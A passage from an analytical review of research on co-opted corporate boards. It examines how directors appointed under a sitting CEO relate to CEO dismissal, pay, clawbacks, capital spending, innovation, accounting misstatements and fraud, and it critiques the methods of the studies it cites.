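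The control for CEO tenure should remove some of this, but it is linear, and Co-option in a CEO's first months is well below what a linear relationship with tenure would predict. Boards seldom dismiss a CEO that early, so a positive coefficient could remain after the control. The coefficient is still 3.832 when Residual Co-option replaces Co-option. The timing of dismissals is therefore a plausible explanation for much of α₃. It is less clear that timing could also make boards look less sensitive to returns, but the definition of a forced departure could explain both the positive coefficient and the lower apparent sensitivity.

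### What counts as a forced departure

Coles and colleagues count a departure as forced if the CEO was under 60 and as voluntary otherwise. They call this scheme approximate and use it because companies often describe dismissals as voluntary departures. The rule misclassifies a 55-year-old who leaves to run a larger company as forced out, and a 62-year-old whom the board pushes out as leaving voluntarily.

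Intel's board gave its CEO, Pat Gelsinger, a choice between retirement and removal in 2024, according to *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*. He was 63, so this rule would classify his departure as voluntary. The Conference Board's *CEO Succession Practices* (2019) sets the age limit at 64, so its figures could count the same departure as a dismissal.

Researchers can classify CEO departures more accurately by reading the news coverage, but they still disagree on some cases. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, classified 4,141 departures using news reports and company filings. They counted 2,193 retirements, 870 dismissals for poor job performance and 153 dismissals for personal conduct. The rest were due to death, illness, new jobs, mergers and other causes. A second reader independently classified 200 of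 the cases and agreed on 87% of them.

Gentry and colleagues then compared their data with three datasets from earlier studies. The correlations among the four datasets ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, although the datasets often covered the same events. One of the earlier datasets listed Ray Irani's exit as CEO of Occidental Petroleum as voluntary. He was 75 and stayed on as executive chairman, but large investors had been demanding change, and Gentry and colleagues consider his exit a negotiated dismissal. Irani had been chairman and CEO for 20 years, so most of his directors had probably joined under him.

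| Study | What counts as forced | Share of company-years |
|---|---|---|
| Coles and colleagues | Any departure before age 60 | 2.5% |
| Gentry and colleagues | Dismissal for performance or conduct, judged from news and filings | about 6% |

Differences in the years and companies studied may explain part of the gap. But the age rule probably misses many dismissals of older CEOs, because it yields fewer than half as many forced departures even though it counts every young CEO who leaves for another job as forced out.

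Missing some dismissals of older CEOs would not necessarily distort the comparison between boards. If the rule overlooks half of the dismissals at highly co-opted boards in both good and bad years, the proportional effect of a bad year stays about the same. Counting voluntary departures as forced is a bigger problem. Suppose two groups of boards behave identically, dismissing 2% of their CEOs in an ordinary year and 4% in a bad one. In the first group, the CEOs are new and only another 0.5% leave by choice before turning 60. In the second, the CEOs have served for many years and can afford to retire early, so another 4% do. The measured dismissal rate rises from 2.5% to 4.5% in the first group and from 6% to 8% in the second.

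Boards in the second group look less sensitive to poor returns, because the rate rises by a third instead of by 80%. They also appear to dismiss more CEOs in every kind of year. Coles and colleagues find the same signs for α₁ and α₃, but in this example co-option has no effect on the boards. The numbers are invented, and the study doesn't show that early retirements follow this pattern. But the test cannot rule it out, and adding industry intercepts to the regression would not help, because the definition of a forced departure would stay the same.

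Gentry and colleagues also ran one model of dismissal on all four datasets. CEOs were more likely to lose their jobs after poor share returns in every dataset, but the size of the effect varied. Moving from the 75th to the 25th percentile of returns raised the chance of dismissal by 52% in their own data and by 68% in one of the others. The co-option result is more sensitive to the choice of classification, because it depends on how the link between returns and dismissal differs from one board to another.

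### Departures caused by poor results

Jenter and Lewellen avoid having to decide who was fired. They define a "performance-induced" departure as one that would not have happened if the company had done well, whether the board or the CEO made the decision. They assume that departures at the best-performing companies have nothing to do with performance, and that the same number would have happened anyway at every other company. The rest follows from

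Chance of a performance-induced departure = (P − P₀) ÷ (1 − P₀)

where P is the chance that a CEO leaves for any reason at a given level of performance, and P₀ is that chance at the best-performing companies. The division allows for CEOs who would have left in the same year anyway.

For example, Jenter and Lewellen find that 6.8% of CEOs a year leave "voluntarily" at companies in the top 5% for performance, and 13.7% at companies in the bottom 5%. The formula gives (0.137 − 0.068) ÷ 0.932, or about 7.4%, so poor results cause roughly half of the apparently voluntary departures at the worst performers. They estimate that poor performance causes between 38% and 55% of all CEO departures, about twice the share that earlier studies classified as forced.

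Long-serving CEOs usually have the most co-opted boards. The rate of performance-induced departures is 7.0% in a CEO's second year, 6.2% in the seventh and eighth years, and 5.3% from the seventeenth year on. That is a fall of about a quarter, while the rate of forced departures falls by more than three-quarters over the same years of tenure. Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of the steeper fall to classification rules that treat most departures around retirement age as voluntary. They also estimate that a new year of results changes the board's opinion of the CEO about as much in the tenth year as in the early years.

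If co-option weakened boards' reactions by as much as Coles and colleagues estimate, performance-induced departures should fall much more steeply with tenure than they do. Some decline should occur even without softening, because the weakest CEOs leave early and those who remain are better on average. The modest decline is the strongest evidence here against a large effect of co-option, but it is indirect. Two CEOs with ten years in office can have very different boards, and an average across tenures does not capture that difference. The data also include CEOs who resigned before their boards had to act, so a tolerant board could still have a normal rate of performance-induced departures.

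The link between results and departures may also have weakened recently. In 2025, 12% of S&P 500 companies in the top three-quarters for shareholder return changed CEO, up from 7% in 2024, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025). The rate for the bottom quarter was only slightly higher, at 14%. These figures include planned retirements, and one year is limited evidence. But if good performers lose their CEOs almost as often as bad ones, researchers need to know why CEOs left before they can measure how boards react to poor results.

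Better data now exist for testing co-option directly. The *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021), which updates Gentry and colleagues' data, overlaps with Naveen's co-option figures for 1996 to 2022. A study could keep the original regression but count dismissals for poor performance at any age instead of using the under-60 rule. If α₁ remained positive, early retirements could not explain the result.

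Recent work has improved the measurement of dismissal without running that test. In *Interlocked Benchmarking*, Chen, Duchin and Fich (2025) study 586 forced departures in 23,369 company-years from 1997 to 2019, which they identify using press reports and the CEO's age. They control for board independence and the CEO's tenure, but not for co-option. They also leave company intercepts out of their logistic regressions, because estimating an intercept for each company from only a few years of data can distort the other coefficients. Coles and colleagues may have used conditional logistic regression, which avoids that problem by comparing years within a company without estimating its intercept.

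Chen and colleagues find that directors judge a CEO partly by comparing the company with others on whose boards they sit. Directors are less likely to miss a company's board meetings when its share return is the lowest among the companies they serve. The more directors for whom the company ranks last, the more likely its CEO is to lose the job, even after allowing for the company's own returns and its industry's.

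These dismissals tend to turn out badly. When the company was the worst performer for at least half of its independent directors, its shares fell 3.4% relative to the market around the dismissal announcement, compared with 1.0% when this was true of fewer than a quarter. Profitability was also weaker afterwards. Some dismissals after poor returns are therefore mistakes. A board that reacts less to a bad year may avoid some of these mistakes, but it may also protect CEOs who should go.

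## Do co-opted boards pay the CEO more?

Boards set the CEO's pay every year but rarely dismiss a CEO, so researchers have far more pay decisions than dismissals to study. CEOs with more co-opted boards earn more. It is harder to tell why, because companies may also pay more to a CEO who carries more risk or whom rivals would like to hire.

### The size of the gap

Coles and colleagues measure pay as everything the company awards in a year, including salary, bonus, and grants of shares and options. The average in their sample was $4.9 million and the median was $2.9 million. A few huge packages would dominate a regression on dollars, so they use the natural logarithm of pay. They also leave out years in which the CEO changed and CEOs with less than a year in the job, because part-year salaries and signing-on awards would distort the comparison. That leaves 12,036 company-years. Without the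 other control variables, the equation is:

ln(Pay) = θ₀ + θ₁ × Co-option + θ₂ × Independence

The controls include the company's sales, share return and profitability, the CEO's tenure and shareholding, and a separate intercept for each company and year.

The estimate of θ₁ is 0.223, with a t-statistic of 3.9. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and an absolute value above about 2 is usually called significant. Coles and colleagues interpret the coefficient as 22.3% more pay for a CEO with a fully co-opted board than for one with no co-opted directors. Reading a coefficient directly as a percentage is accurate only when the coefficient is small, and the exact figure here is e^0.223 − 1, or 25%.

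Going from no co-option to full co-option is associated with about 25% more CEO pay, the same as doubling a company's sales in the same regression. Most boards differ by less than that. One standard deviation more co-option is associated with about 7% more pay, or $345,380 a year for a CEO on average pay and about $200,000 for the median CEO. On a ten-seat board, replacing one director who predates the CEO is associated with about $110,000 more a year at average pay.

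Pay is higher for CEOs whose boards have filled with new directors faster than usual, but it doesn't simply rise with years in the job. When Coles and colleagues include both Co-option and CEO tenure in the regression, each extra year of tenure is associated with 0.8% less pay. Co-option normally rises by about 0.03 a year, which is associated with about 0.7% more pay, so the two effects nearly cancel for a CEO whose board changes at the usual pace. When they leave Co-option out, tenure has no detectable effect on pay.

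The coefficient on Residual Co-option is 0.227, but this is not an independent check. The regression already includes tenure, so the coefficient must be nearly the same as the one on Co-option.

Tenure-Weighted Co-option has a smaller coefficient, 0.133, significant only at the 10% level. If directors became more generous the longer they served with a CEO, the weighted measure should predict pay better than the simple one, but it predicts pay less well. Perhaps new directors are generous from the start, or are just inexperienced and ready to approve what others propose. Coles and colleagues tested for inexperience by adding the directors' average tenure to the regression, and the co-option result held.

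Co-option is linked to higher CEO pay even when the co-opted directors are formally independent. The coefficient is 0.262 and clearly significant for co-opted independent directors, but 0.130 and insignificant for co-opted directors who are not independent. Coles and colleagues conclude that the independent directors drive the result, but the second estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about −0.10 to 0.36), so the two groups may not differ. Independent directors who joined before the CEO took office are associated with lower pay (a coefficient of −0.210), and the conventional measure of independence is associated with slightly higher pay, if anything.

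### Is the extra pay a reward for risk?

Higher pay by itself is weak evidence of favouritism, because companies have to pay CEOs for bearing risk. Suppose a CEO can choose between a fixed $4 million and a contract that pays either $2 million or $8 million with equal probability. A CEO who cares equally about doubling and halving their income would value the two equally, but the risky contract costs the company $5 million on average, 25% more than the fixed one. Shareholders may still prefer the risky contract if it leads the CEO to work harder or make better decisions.

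If co-opted boards paid more for this reason, pay-performance sensitivity, or delta, should rise with Co-option. Using 11,539 company-years, Coles and colleagues estimate that delta is $296,485 lower on a fully co-opted board than on one with no co-opted directors, a difference equal to 38% of the average delta. The difference is not significant (t = −1.6), so it does not show that co-opted boards weaken the CEO's incentives.

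The argument only requires that delta doesn't rise by much, and the estimate is better evidence for that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −$660,000 to +$65,000. Even a $65,000 increase would be only about 8% of the average delta, which is far too little to explain a quarter more pay.

Co-opted boards don't appear to give the CEO a higher delta, which would tie the CEO's wealth more closely to the share price, though one might expect them to. Delta is lower where more directors are independent, and Coles and colleagues suggest that close monitoring and strong incentives may substitute for each other. If they do, a board that watches the CEO less should set a higher delta.

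The evidence supports the conclusion that the extra pay is not compensation for more exposure to the share price (delta), but not the broader inference by Coles and colleagues that co-opted boards adopt pay policies that favour the CEO. CEOs might still earn the extra pay through ability, which delta does not measure. The result is also less clear in the natural experiment based on the 2002 listing rules, which gives a larger pay coefficient of 0.84 but a positive, though insignificant, estimate for delta.

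### Changing the terms of the contract

A board can also be generous by changing how it judges performance, which delta does not capture. Suppose a CEO's bonus depends equally on profit growth and share return. Profits grow by 20% and the shares fall by 10%, giving an average score of 5%. If the board decides afterwards that profit growth should count for 80%, the score becomes 14%. The next year, profits fall and the shares do well, so the board shifts the weight to share return. The bonus is tied to real measures of performance every year, but bad results hardly reduce it.

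Morse, Nanda and Seru (2010), in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?*, looked for this pattern in a large panel of US companies from 1992 to 2003. They estimate that such "rigging" explains 10% to 30% of the sensitivity of incentive pay to performance, and link it to weaker performance and lower company value afterwards. According to Coles and colleagues, the study measures CEO power by whether the CEO is also chairman and president, whether insiders dominate the board, and what share of the directors joined under the CEO. Only the last resembles co-option, so the study can't isolate the effect of co-option.

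Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, objects that almost all companies change their incentive contracts after the fact, including those with weak CEOs. The original regression didn't control for this tendency, so its estimate for powerful CEOs included it. When Wan controls for it, the extra change linked to powerful CEOs falls by 55% and is no longer significant. The results also depend on how the regression adjusts for industry performance and treats extreme values. In a reply, *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs*, Morse and colleagues argue that the companies in their data lost value by changing contracts, which wouldn't happen if the changes served shareholders. This is a reasonable argument that the changes are harmful, but it doesn't establish that powerful CEOs get more of them.

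*Not clawing the hand that feeds you* (Huang, Lim and Ng, 2019) measures co-option directly in a study of clawbacks. A clawback lets a company recover pay from an executive, usually after it has had to correct its published accounts. The study covers 2,900 company-years from 2007 to 2013, at companies that adopted a clawback during those years. It leaves out banks and other financial companies because the government had imposed clawbacks on those it bailed out.

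In a logistic regression with company and year intercepts, the coefficient on Co-option is −1.616. Huang and colleagues calculate that one standard deviation more Co-option lowers the probability of having a clawback by 11.95 percentage points (which they write as "11.95%"). Their formula mistakenly uses the average of Co-option (44.2%) instead of the share of company-years with a clawback (40.5%). Correcting this lowers the estimate only slightly, to about 11.7 points.

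The link is stronger when at least one co-opted director sits on the compensation committee, which proposes the CEO's pay. It is also stronger at companies that have restated their accounts in the past two years because of an accounting failure, fraud or a regulator's investigation. Directors who want to protect the CEO would have the most reason to resist a clawback at these companies, which are more likely to have to use one.

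Timing could explain part of the result. A company may find it easiest to add a clawback when it writes a new CEO's contract, which is also when Co-option drops to zero. Huang and colleagues control for CEO tenure and for years in which the CEO changes. They get the same result when they drop the years after a company's first adoption, so timing probably doesn't explain all of it.

The clawbacks cost CEOs very little. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Babenko and others in which only three of 242 companies that restated their accounts after adopting a clawback recovered any pay. The result is therefore better evidence of directors' willingness to adopt a rule that could hurt the CEO than of the amount of pay at stake. Boards of US-listed companies have had no choice since late 2023, when stock-exchange rules began requiring a clawback policy.

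### When the CEO also appoints the finance chief

A CEO's pay can depend on the chief financial officer (CFO) as well as the board. The CFO oversees the accounts, and bonuses and share prices often depend on whether reported earnings meet stock analysts' forecasts. In *Chief Financial Officer Co-option and Chief Executive Officer Compensation*, Dikolli, Heater, Mayew and Sethuraman find that CEOs earn about 10% more if their CFO is co-opted, meaning that the CFO took the job after the CEO did.

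*Incumbent CEOs Working With New CFOs Earn 10% More Money*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, draws on nearly 18,000 observations of S&P 1500 companies from 1993 to 2015. Median CEO pay was $3.19 million, so the 10% premium is worth more than $300,000 a year. It is concentrated in the CFO's first three years and in the parts of pay that depend on meeting analysts' forecasts. Mayew's explanation is that new CFOs fear being fired and have few allies in the company, but over time gain the standing to refuse the CEO.

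Dikolli and colleagues find that these CFOs help mainly by inflating earnings. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US financial reporting, they mostly did this through accounting estimates. Afterwards they turned to business decisions that raise current profits but reduce later ones, such as cutting research spending.

The size of the premium is less certain than its direction. In the abstract of an earlier draft, on the University of Melbourne's page *Melbourne Accounting Research Seminar*, the estimate was about 5.5%, and the explanation was that the CFOs met their targets mainly by getting analysts to lower their forecasts during the year. Both the estimate and the explanation changed before publication.

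A board with no co-opted directors could therefore still overpay the CEO by applying a fair contract to inflated earnings. A CEO who has been in office long enough to have a co-opted board has often appointed the CFO too, and Coles and colleagues don't control for when the CFO joined. Some of the extra pay they link to the board may instead come from inflated earnings.

### CEOs whom other companies want

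A CEO whom other companies want, and who would be hard to replace, can bargain for both higher pay and a friendlier board, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's model. Pay and co-option could then rise together without any director doing the CEO a favour. Company intercepts don't solve this problem, because a company's intercept stays the same when it replaces a mediocre CEO with an excellent one. Controlling for profits and share returns helps, but a board may know things about its CEO that haven't yet shown up in the results.

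Measuring the CEO's pay relative to other executives' pay doesn't settle whether high pay reflects the CEO's power. Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2009), in *The CEO Pay Slice*, used the CEO's share of the total pay of the company's top five executives, which removes whatever raises pay for the whole team, such as company size. But they recognise that a large share may reflect the CEO's importance as well as power. They find that dismissal is less sensitive to performance where the share is larger, which fits both explanations, because a board would also be slow to dismiss a CEO it can't easily replace.

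*Corporate governance, chief executive officer compensation, and firm performance* (Core, Holthausen and Larcker, 1999) studied 205 large US companies, using 495 observations from a pay consultancy's surveys in 1982 to 1984. After accounting for economic factors such as size, performance and risk, it found that pay was higher where the CEO had appointed the outside directors, where the CEO chaired the board, and where the outside directors sat on more than three other boards. Pay was lower where an outside shareholder held at least 5% of the shares.

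If companies with these features simply needed an especially good CEO, the extra pay should lead to good results, or at least not bad ones. Core and colleagues calculated how much of each CEO's pay the board and ownership features predicted, and compared it with the company's later performance. Companies with more of this predicted excess pay later had worse operating results and lower share returns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were paying for talent.

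The test has two weaknesses. The excess pay reflects all the board and ownership features together, so the poor results can't be attributed to CEO-appointed directors in particular. CEOs may also gain influence over their boards after unusually good years, and results tend to return to normal after such years whether or not the board has become too friendly.

Two other findings also count against talent as the whole explanation. Graham and colleagues found that share prices rose when powerful CEOs died or left through illness. Huang and colleagues found that, for clawbacks, it matters whether a co-opted director sits on the compensation committee, which a CEO's talent does not readily explain.

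Some evidence, however, suggests that co-option may benefit shareholders at certain companies. In preliminary results, Coles and colleagues report that co-option is higher at companies that seem to rely more on a CEO's specialised knowledge, such as those that spend heavily on research. They also report that market value relative to assets rises with co-option at these companies, but they have not published the details. A secure CEO may have more reason to learn skills that are useless elsewhere, and shareholders may gain from providing that security. But Morse and colleagues find that rigging is also more common where the CEO's skills matter more and the company's prospects are less certain. A CEO at such a company is hard to replace and hard to check, so both explanations predict high pay there.

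## Do co-opted boards check investment and accounts less?

A CEO's pay is small compared with the sums the CEO helps to spend. The average company in Coles and colleagues' sample had annual capital expenditure (buildings, machinery and other long-lived equipment) equal to 5.2% of the book value of its assets. For a company with $5 billion of assets, that is $260 million a year, against average CEO pay of $4.9 million. A board that approves projects too readily could cost shareholders far more than one that overpays the CEO.

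CEOs have reasons to want more investment than shareholders do. A bigger company gives the CEO more resources to command, more standing in the industry, and usually more pay.

### Capital spending

Coles and colleagues regress capital expenditure, as a fraction of assets, on Co-option and board independence, using 16,041 company-years. They control for other influences on investment, such as cash flow, sales growth, debt and growth prospects. Each company and each year again has its own intercept.

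The coefficient on Co-option is 0.005 (t = 2.5). Since average investment is 0.052, a fully co-opted board goes with about 10% more capital spending than a board with no co-opted directors, or $25 million a year for the company with $5 billion of assets. A one-standard-deviation increase in Co-option goes with 3% more spending, or about $8 million. The 95% confidence interval for the 10% difference runs from roughly 2% to 17%, so the true difference could be very small.

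The regression also includes Tobin's q, the market value of a company divided by the book value of its assets, which economists use as a rough sign of the quality of its investment opportunities. The coefficient on q is also 0.005, so going from a board with no co-opted directors to a fully co-opted one is associated with as much extra spending as a rise of 1 in q. For q to rise by 1, the company's market value must grow by the entire book value of its assets, so by that comparison 10% is not trivial.

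Co-opted independent directors seemed to matter most for pay, but for investment the coefficient is larger for co-opted directors who are not independent (0.010) than for those who are (0.005). The estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference, but a difference would be plausible because executives who joined the board under the CEO may want growth as much as the CEO does. Independent directors who joined before the CEO took office are associated with lower investment (−0.006).

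The investment result is less robust than the results on dismissal and pay, which hold when Coles and colleagues replace the company intercepts with industry ones. The coefficient for investment is then no longer significant. So a company tends to invest more in the years when its board is more co-opted, but companies with more co-opted boards do not reliably invest more than others in their industry. The estimate from the 2002 listing rules is also positive but insignificant.

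One explanation is that lasting differences between companies hide the effect when researchers compare one company with another. Another is that the result reflects changes of CEO more than co-option. New CEOs, whose Co-option starts at zero, often cut spending and sell businesses. Investment would then be low when Co-option is low, regardless of the directors' attitude to the CEO. The linear control for tenure would not fully account for a sharp cut in the first year or two.

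### The CEO investment cycle

Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016) found in *CEO Investment Cycles* that companies dispose of fewer operations and invest more over a CEO's tenure, so assets and employment grow faster, until a successor arrives and the cycle starts again. The swing in the investment rate is of the same order of magnitude as the effects of business cycles or difficulty in raising money.

In the 2013 working paper, Pan and colleagues attribute the first half of the cycle to a new CEO selling or closing poorly performing operations that the previous CEO had set up and would not give up. They attribute the second half to the CEO later gaining control of the board and investing too much. They find no evidence that changes in the CEO's skill or in the company's productivity explain the cycle.

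They measure control of the board with a fraction much like Co-option. In a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *The CEO Investment Cycle* (2013), they report that this fraction accounts for the link between a CEO's tenure and investment. Coles and colleagues find that CEO tenure has no effect on capital spending when they leave Co-option out of their regression. The two studies may measure investment differently. Both find more of it where the CEO has appointed more of the board, but they disagree about whether it rises with tenure.

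Coles and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the extra spending harms shareholders. A 10% increase would be welcome at a company that had been investing too little. Pan and colleagues have evidence on this from acquisitions, because investors react to them within days. If a buyer's shares fall relative to the market when it announces a deal, investors probably think it is paying too much or buying the wrong business. The average reaction worsens over a CEO's tenure and is negative in the later part, and the decline is related to the CEO's control of the board.

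This is the best evidence that the additional investment is wasteful, but it comes from acquisitions, not capital expenditure. An overambitious purchase of a rival doesn't show that the same company builds too many factories. A CEO may also make the most obvious acquisitions early and be left with worse ones later, under any board. That would explain why deals get worse with time, but it less easily explains why they get worse as the co-opted share of the board rises.

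Outside investors can sometimes correct bad investment by buying the company and replacing its managers. Boards can make this harder with anti-takeover provisions, such as rules that prevent a buyer from replacing all the directors at one meeting. Miah, Hasan and Mollah report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that US companies with co-opted boards have more of these provisions, and that the link is weaker where more of the executives are women. A CEO with a co-opted board may therefore be less likely to be removed by a buyer, as well as by the directors.

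### More patents

Protection from dismissal could also lead to better investment. A new drug or a new kind of engine may take ten years to develop and will probably fail. A CEO who expects to be fired after a failure has good reason to choose a safer project, even when the risky one is worth more to shareholders on average.

Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021), in *The bright side of co-opted boards*, tested this idea on 1,709 US companies from 1996 to 2009, against the rival prediction that secure managers prefer a "quiet life" and avoid difficult projects. For a typical company, one more co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year, or about one every five years, and with 0.18 more citations to its patents, after adjustment. Citations by other inventors are a rough guide to a patent's importance. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that co-opted directors free the CEO to take risks,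 partly by supporting the CEO when a project fails.

The effect comes mostly from co-opted directors who are independent. For co-opted directors as a whole, it is fairly weak and depends on the measure and the other variables in the regression. For independent co-opted directors, it is more consistent and holds after controlling for "friendly" boards, whose directors have social ties to the CEO.

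But this leaves open whether co-option or independence is responsible for the additional patents. Nguyen and colleagues cite Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), who found that companies with more independent boards have more patents and more citations. The 2002 listing rules raised co-option along with independence, so a company could have more co-opted independent directors and more patents simply because its board had become more independent. Comparing independent directors who joined before the CEO with those who joined after would help separate the two explanations. If protection explains the patents, only the directors who joined after the CEO should be associated with more of them.

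Patents are also an incomplete measure of success, because a company can spend too much to obtain them. Market value is closer to what shareholders care about, and Coles and colleagues report a preliminary finding that it rises relative to assets with co-option at companies that depend on a CEO's specialised knowledge. They identify these companies by heavy research spending, growth rates that vary widely within the industry, and high company-specific risk. They held back the detailed results until they had a better theory and better statistical methods, so the finding justifies further research but shouldn't be relied on as evidence.

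### When is protection worth its cost?

Suppose a CEO can start a project that costs $100 million and later returns either $400 million or nothing. On average, shareholders gain $20 million if the chance of success is 30% and lose $20 million if it is 20%. The CEO owns 1% of the shares, expects $450,000 of extra pay from running a bigger company, and would lose $5 million if dismissed. A failed project raises the risk of dismissal by 20 percentage points under a strict board and by 5 points under a lenient one.

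For the better project under the strict board, the CEO expects $200,000 from the shares and $450,000 in extra pay, but faces an expected loss of $700,000 from dismissal (70% × 20% × $5 million). The CEO would be $50,000 worse off and so turns the project down. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation.

| Chance of success | Average result for shareholders | CEO's average gain, strict board | CEO's average gain, lenient board |
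|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +$20 million | −$50,000 | +$475,000 |
| 20% | −$20 million | −$550,000 | +$50,000 |

The strict board blocks both projects and the lenient board lets both through. Shareholders are better off with the lenient board if the company has more good projects of this kind than bad ones, and with the strict board if it has more bad ones. Leniency may therefore explain why researchers can find both more patents and worse acquisitions at companies with co-opted boards. *Board co-option and corporate environmental orientation* reviews earlier research and describes the results on co-option as mixed, citing the findings on innovation alongside a study that links co-option to a higher risk of default. Companies that take more risks default more often, so that study does not show whether the risks were good ones.

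If the CEO owned 2% of the shares instead of 1%, the CEO would accept the good project and reject the bad one under either board, so shareholders would no longer need the lenient one. A larger shareholding discourages bad projects, which leniency encourages, but it also exposes the CEO to more risk, and the CEO may ask for higher pay in return.

The economic theory that Nguyen and colleagues rely on also has two parts. To encourage innovation, contracts should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. Co-opted boards seem to provide the tolerance, but Coles and colleagues find no sign that they give the CEO a stronger stake in the share price. The timing also fits the theory poorly. A new CEO with long-term plans has no co-opted directors and therefore the least protection, while a CEO who has served for fifteen years usually has the most, after early projects have had time to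 succeed or fail.

Protection also covers CEOs who fail through poor judgment, a drawback that the table leaves out. In the Hermalin–Weisbach model, the option to replace a CEO is worth less when the CEO has a strong record. Leniency therefore does the least harm when the CEO has a strong record and the company's projects often fail for reasons outside the CEO's control. The case for leniency is much weaker for a mediocre CEO at a company with predictable results.

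### The audit committee

Shareholders might want a board to forgive a failed research project, but they have no reason to want it to overlook false figures in the accounts.

The board's audit committee oversees financial reporting and deals with the outside auditor. US listing rules require all its members to be independent, but they may have joined the board under the current CEO. Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees*, measured the share of each committee's members who had. Companies where this share was higher had more misstatements in their accounts and larger discretionary accruals.

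Accruals are the accounting entries that make reported profit differ from cash received. Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods on credit. If it expects 5% to go unpaid, it deducts $5 million from profit. If it expects 2%, it deducts $2 million, so profit is $3 million higher on the same sales and cash received. Researchers estimate the accruals a company's ordinary business would produce and call the rest discretionary, because managers may have chosen them.

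Cassell and colleagues used the absolute size of discretionary accruals, which counts overly cautious estimates as well as overly optimistic ones, so their accruals result shows that managers use more latitude, but not necessarily to inflate profit. The study's finding on misstatements is stronger evidence of weak oversight. It is probably an underestimate, because a misstatement enters the data only after someone has found it, and a weak committee will find fewer.

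Shakri, Chung and Ryu, in *Between the lines*, similarly find that accounting controversies are more frequent at US companies with a higher proportion of co-opted directors. The link remains when they take into account the CEO's power and earnings management, the deliberate shaping of reported profit.

### Committing fraud and getting caught

Fraud is harder to study than misstatement, because successful frauds are by definition missing from the data. What researchers observe is

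Chance of an exposed fraud = chance of committing fraud × chance that someone detects it

If one group of companies has a 10% chance of committing fraud and 30% of its frauds are detected, while another has a 15% chance and 20% are detected, both have a 3% chance of an exposed fraud. A study that counted scandals would find no difference between the groups, even though the second commits 50% more frauds.

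Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, therefore estimated the two chances separately for US companies from 1996 to 2006. Their measure of connectedness is based on how many of the company's top executives and directors took up their posts during the current CEO's tenure, so it is wider than Co-option, which covers only the board. Executives matter because falsifying accounts usually takes several people, and a CEO may find it easier to enlist a finance chief who owes the job to the CEO, while directors are responsible for noticing false accounts.

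They find that companies with more of these appointees are more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. When a fraud does come to light, the CEO is also less likely to be dismissed. The three effects reinforce each other. To use invented numbers, if a CEO who commits fraud has a 30% chance of being caught and then an 80% chance of being dismissed, the overall risk of losing the job is 24%. If those chances fall to 20% and 60%, the risk is 12%, so modest changes at each stage can halve the deterrent.

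The result on dismissal after fraud is also easier to interpret than the finding that co-opted boards react less to poor returns. Poor returns may be bad luck, so a board may be right to keep its CEO, but it has much less excuse for doing so after a fraud is exposed.

A CEO who intends to commit fraud may choose colleagues who will go along with it, in which case the appointments reflect the CEO's character and do not cause the fraud. To address this, Khanna and colleagues used the deaths of executives and directors as an instrument, meaning something that changes the number of appointees but should not otherwise affect fraud. After a death, the company has to fill the post under the current CEO at a time the CEO did not choose. If fraud is then more common, the CEO's plans are less likely to explain the link between appointments and fraud.

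Deaths are a sensible choice because the CEO doesn't control when they leave a post vacant, but the CEO still chooses, or helps to choose, the replacement. A death may also affect fraud in other ways. The person who died may have been the one most likely to object, or the only one who understood a complicated part of the accounts.

### Old friends and new appointees

Khanna and colleagues also examined ties that the CEO had formed with executives and directors through a university, a previous employer or a club, and found no significant effect on fraud. If that is right, attending college with the CEO matters less than being appointed under the CEO, and independence rules that looked for old friendships would miss the more important connection.

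Social ties may still influence whom the CEO favours as a candidate, as Hwang and Kim suggest. If they do, some appointees will be old friends, and a measure of friendship will explain little more in a regression that already includes appointments. Biographies are also a poor guide to friendship, because two people who worked for the same bank in the same decade may never have met. Such errors make a real effect harder to detect. The evidence supports looking at appointments first, but it doesn't show that friendship is harmless.

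### Misconduct outside the accounts

Many offences, such as chemical leaks or unsafe working conditions, don't involve the CEO personally. Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, find that companies with more co-opted boards also have more misconduct of this kind, especially environmental and workplace violations. In their sample of public US companies from 2001 to 2015, one standard deviation more co-option went with 4.3% more misconduct.

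The effect is small, and gratitude to the CEO doesn't obviously explain it. Few CEOs want a chemical leak, so loyalty would give a director no reason to ignore the risk of one. *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, by Zaman and colleagues, also finds that co-opted directors propose fewer agenda items and attend fewer meetings. These directors may be less diligent in general, not only reluctant to confront the CEO. This would fit the Hermalin–Weisbach model, in which directors dislike monitoring.

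Counts of violations also depend on how often regulators inspect a company and what they choose to punish. A company that builds more plants will have more sites to inspect and more accidents to report. If co-opted boards do approve more capital spending, some of the additional environmental and workplace violations could come from the company's growth rather than less attentive directors.

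## Do the CEO's appointments cause the weaker oversight?

Where more of the board is co-opted, dismissal depends less on the company's returns, the CEO earns more, and the company invests more. The appointments may not be the reason. A CEO with fifteen years in office has had time to gain power in other ways. New directors may approve whatever the CEO proposes because they don't yet know the business. A co-opted board may also be one with many insiders. Or the CEO may be very good at the job, in which case the directors are right to trust the CEO and pay generously.

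Coles and colleagues test directly whether long tenure, inexperience or insiders could explain their results. They have no direct test of whether the CEO's ability could, and rely on the 2002 listing rules to address that explanation.

### Long tenure and inexperienced directors

The main regressions already control for the CEO's tenure. A more informative check replaces Co-option with tenure. If co-option only reflected long service, tenure should give the same results. But tenure has no effect on pay or capital spending, and longer-serving CEOs have a higher rather than lower delta.

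With tenure alone in the regression, however, dismissal again becomes less sensitive to returns the longer the CEO has been in office. Residual Co-option also gave its weakest result for dismissal. Long tenure is therefore a poor explanation for the higher pay, but it could still account for some of the boards' tolerance of poor returns.

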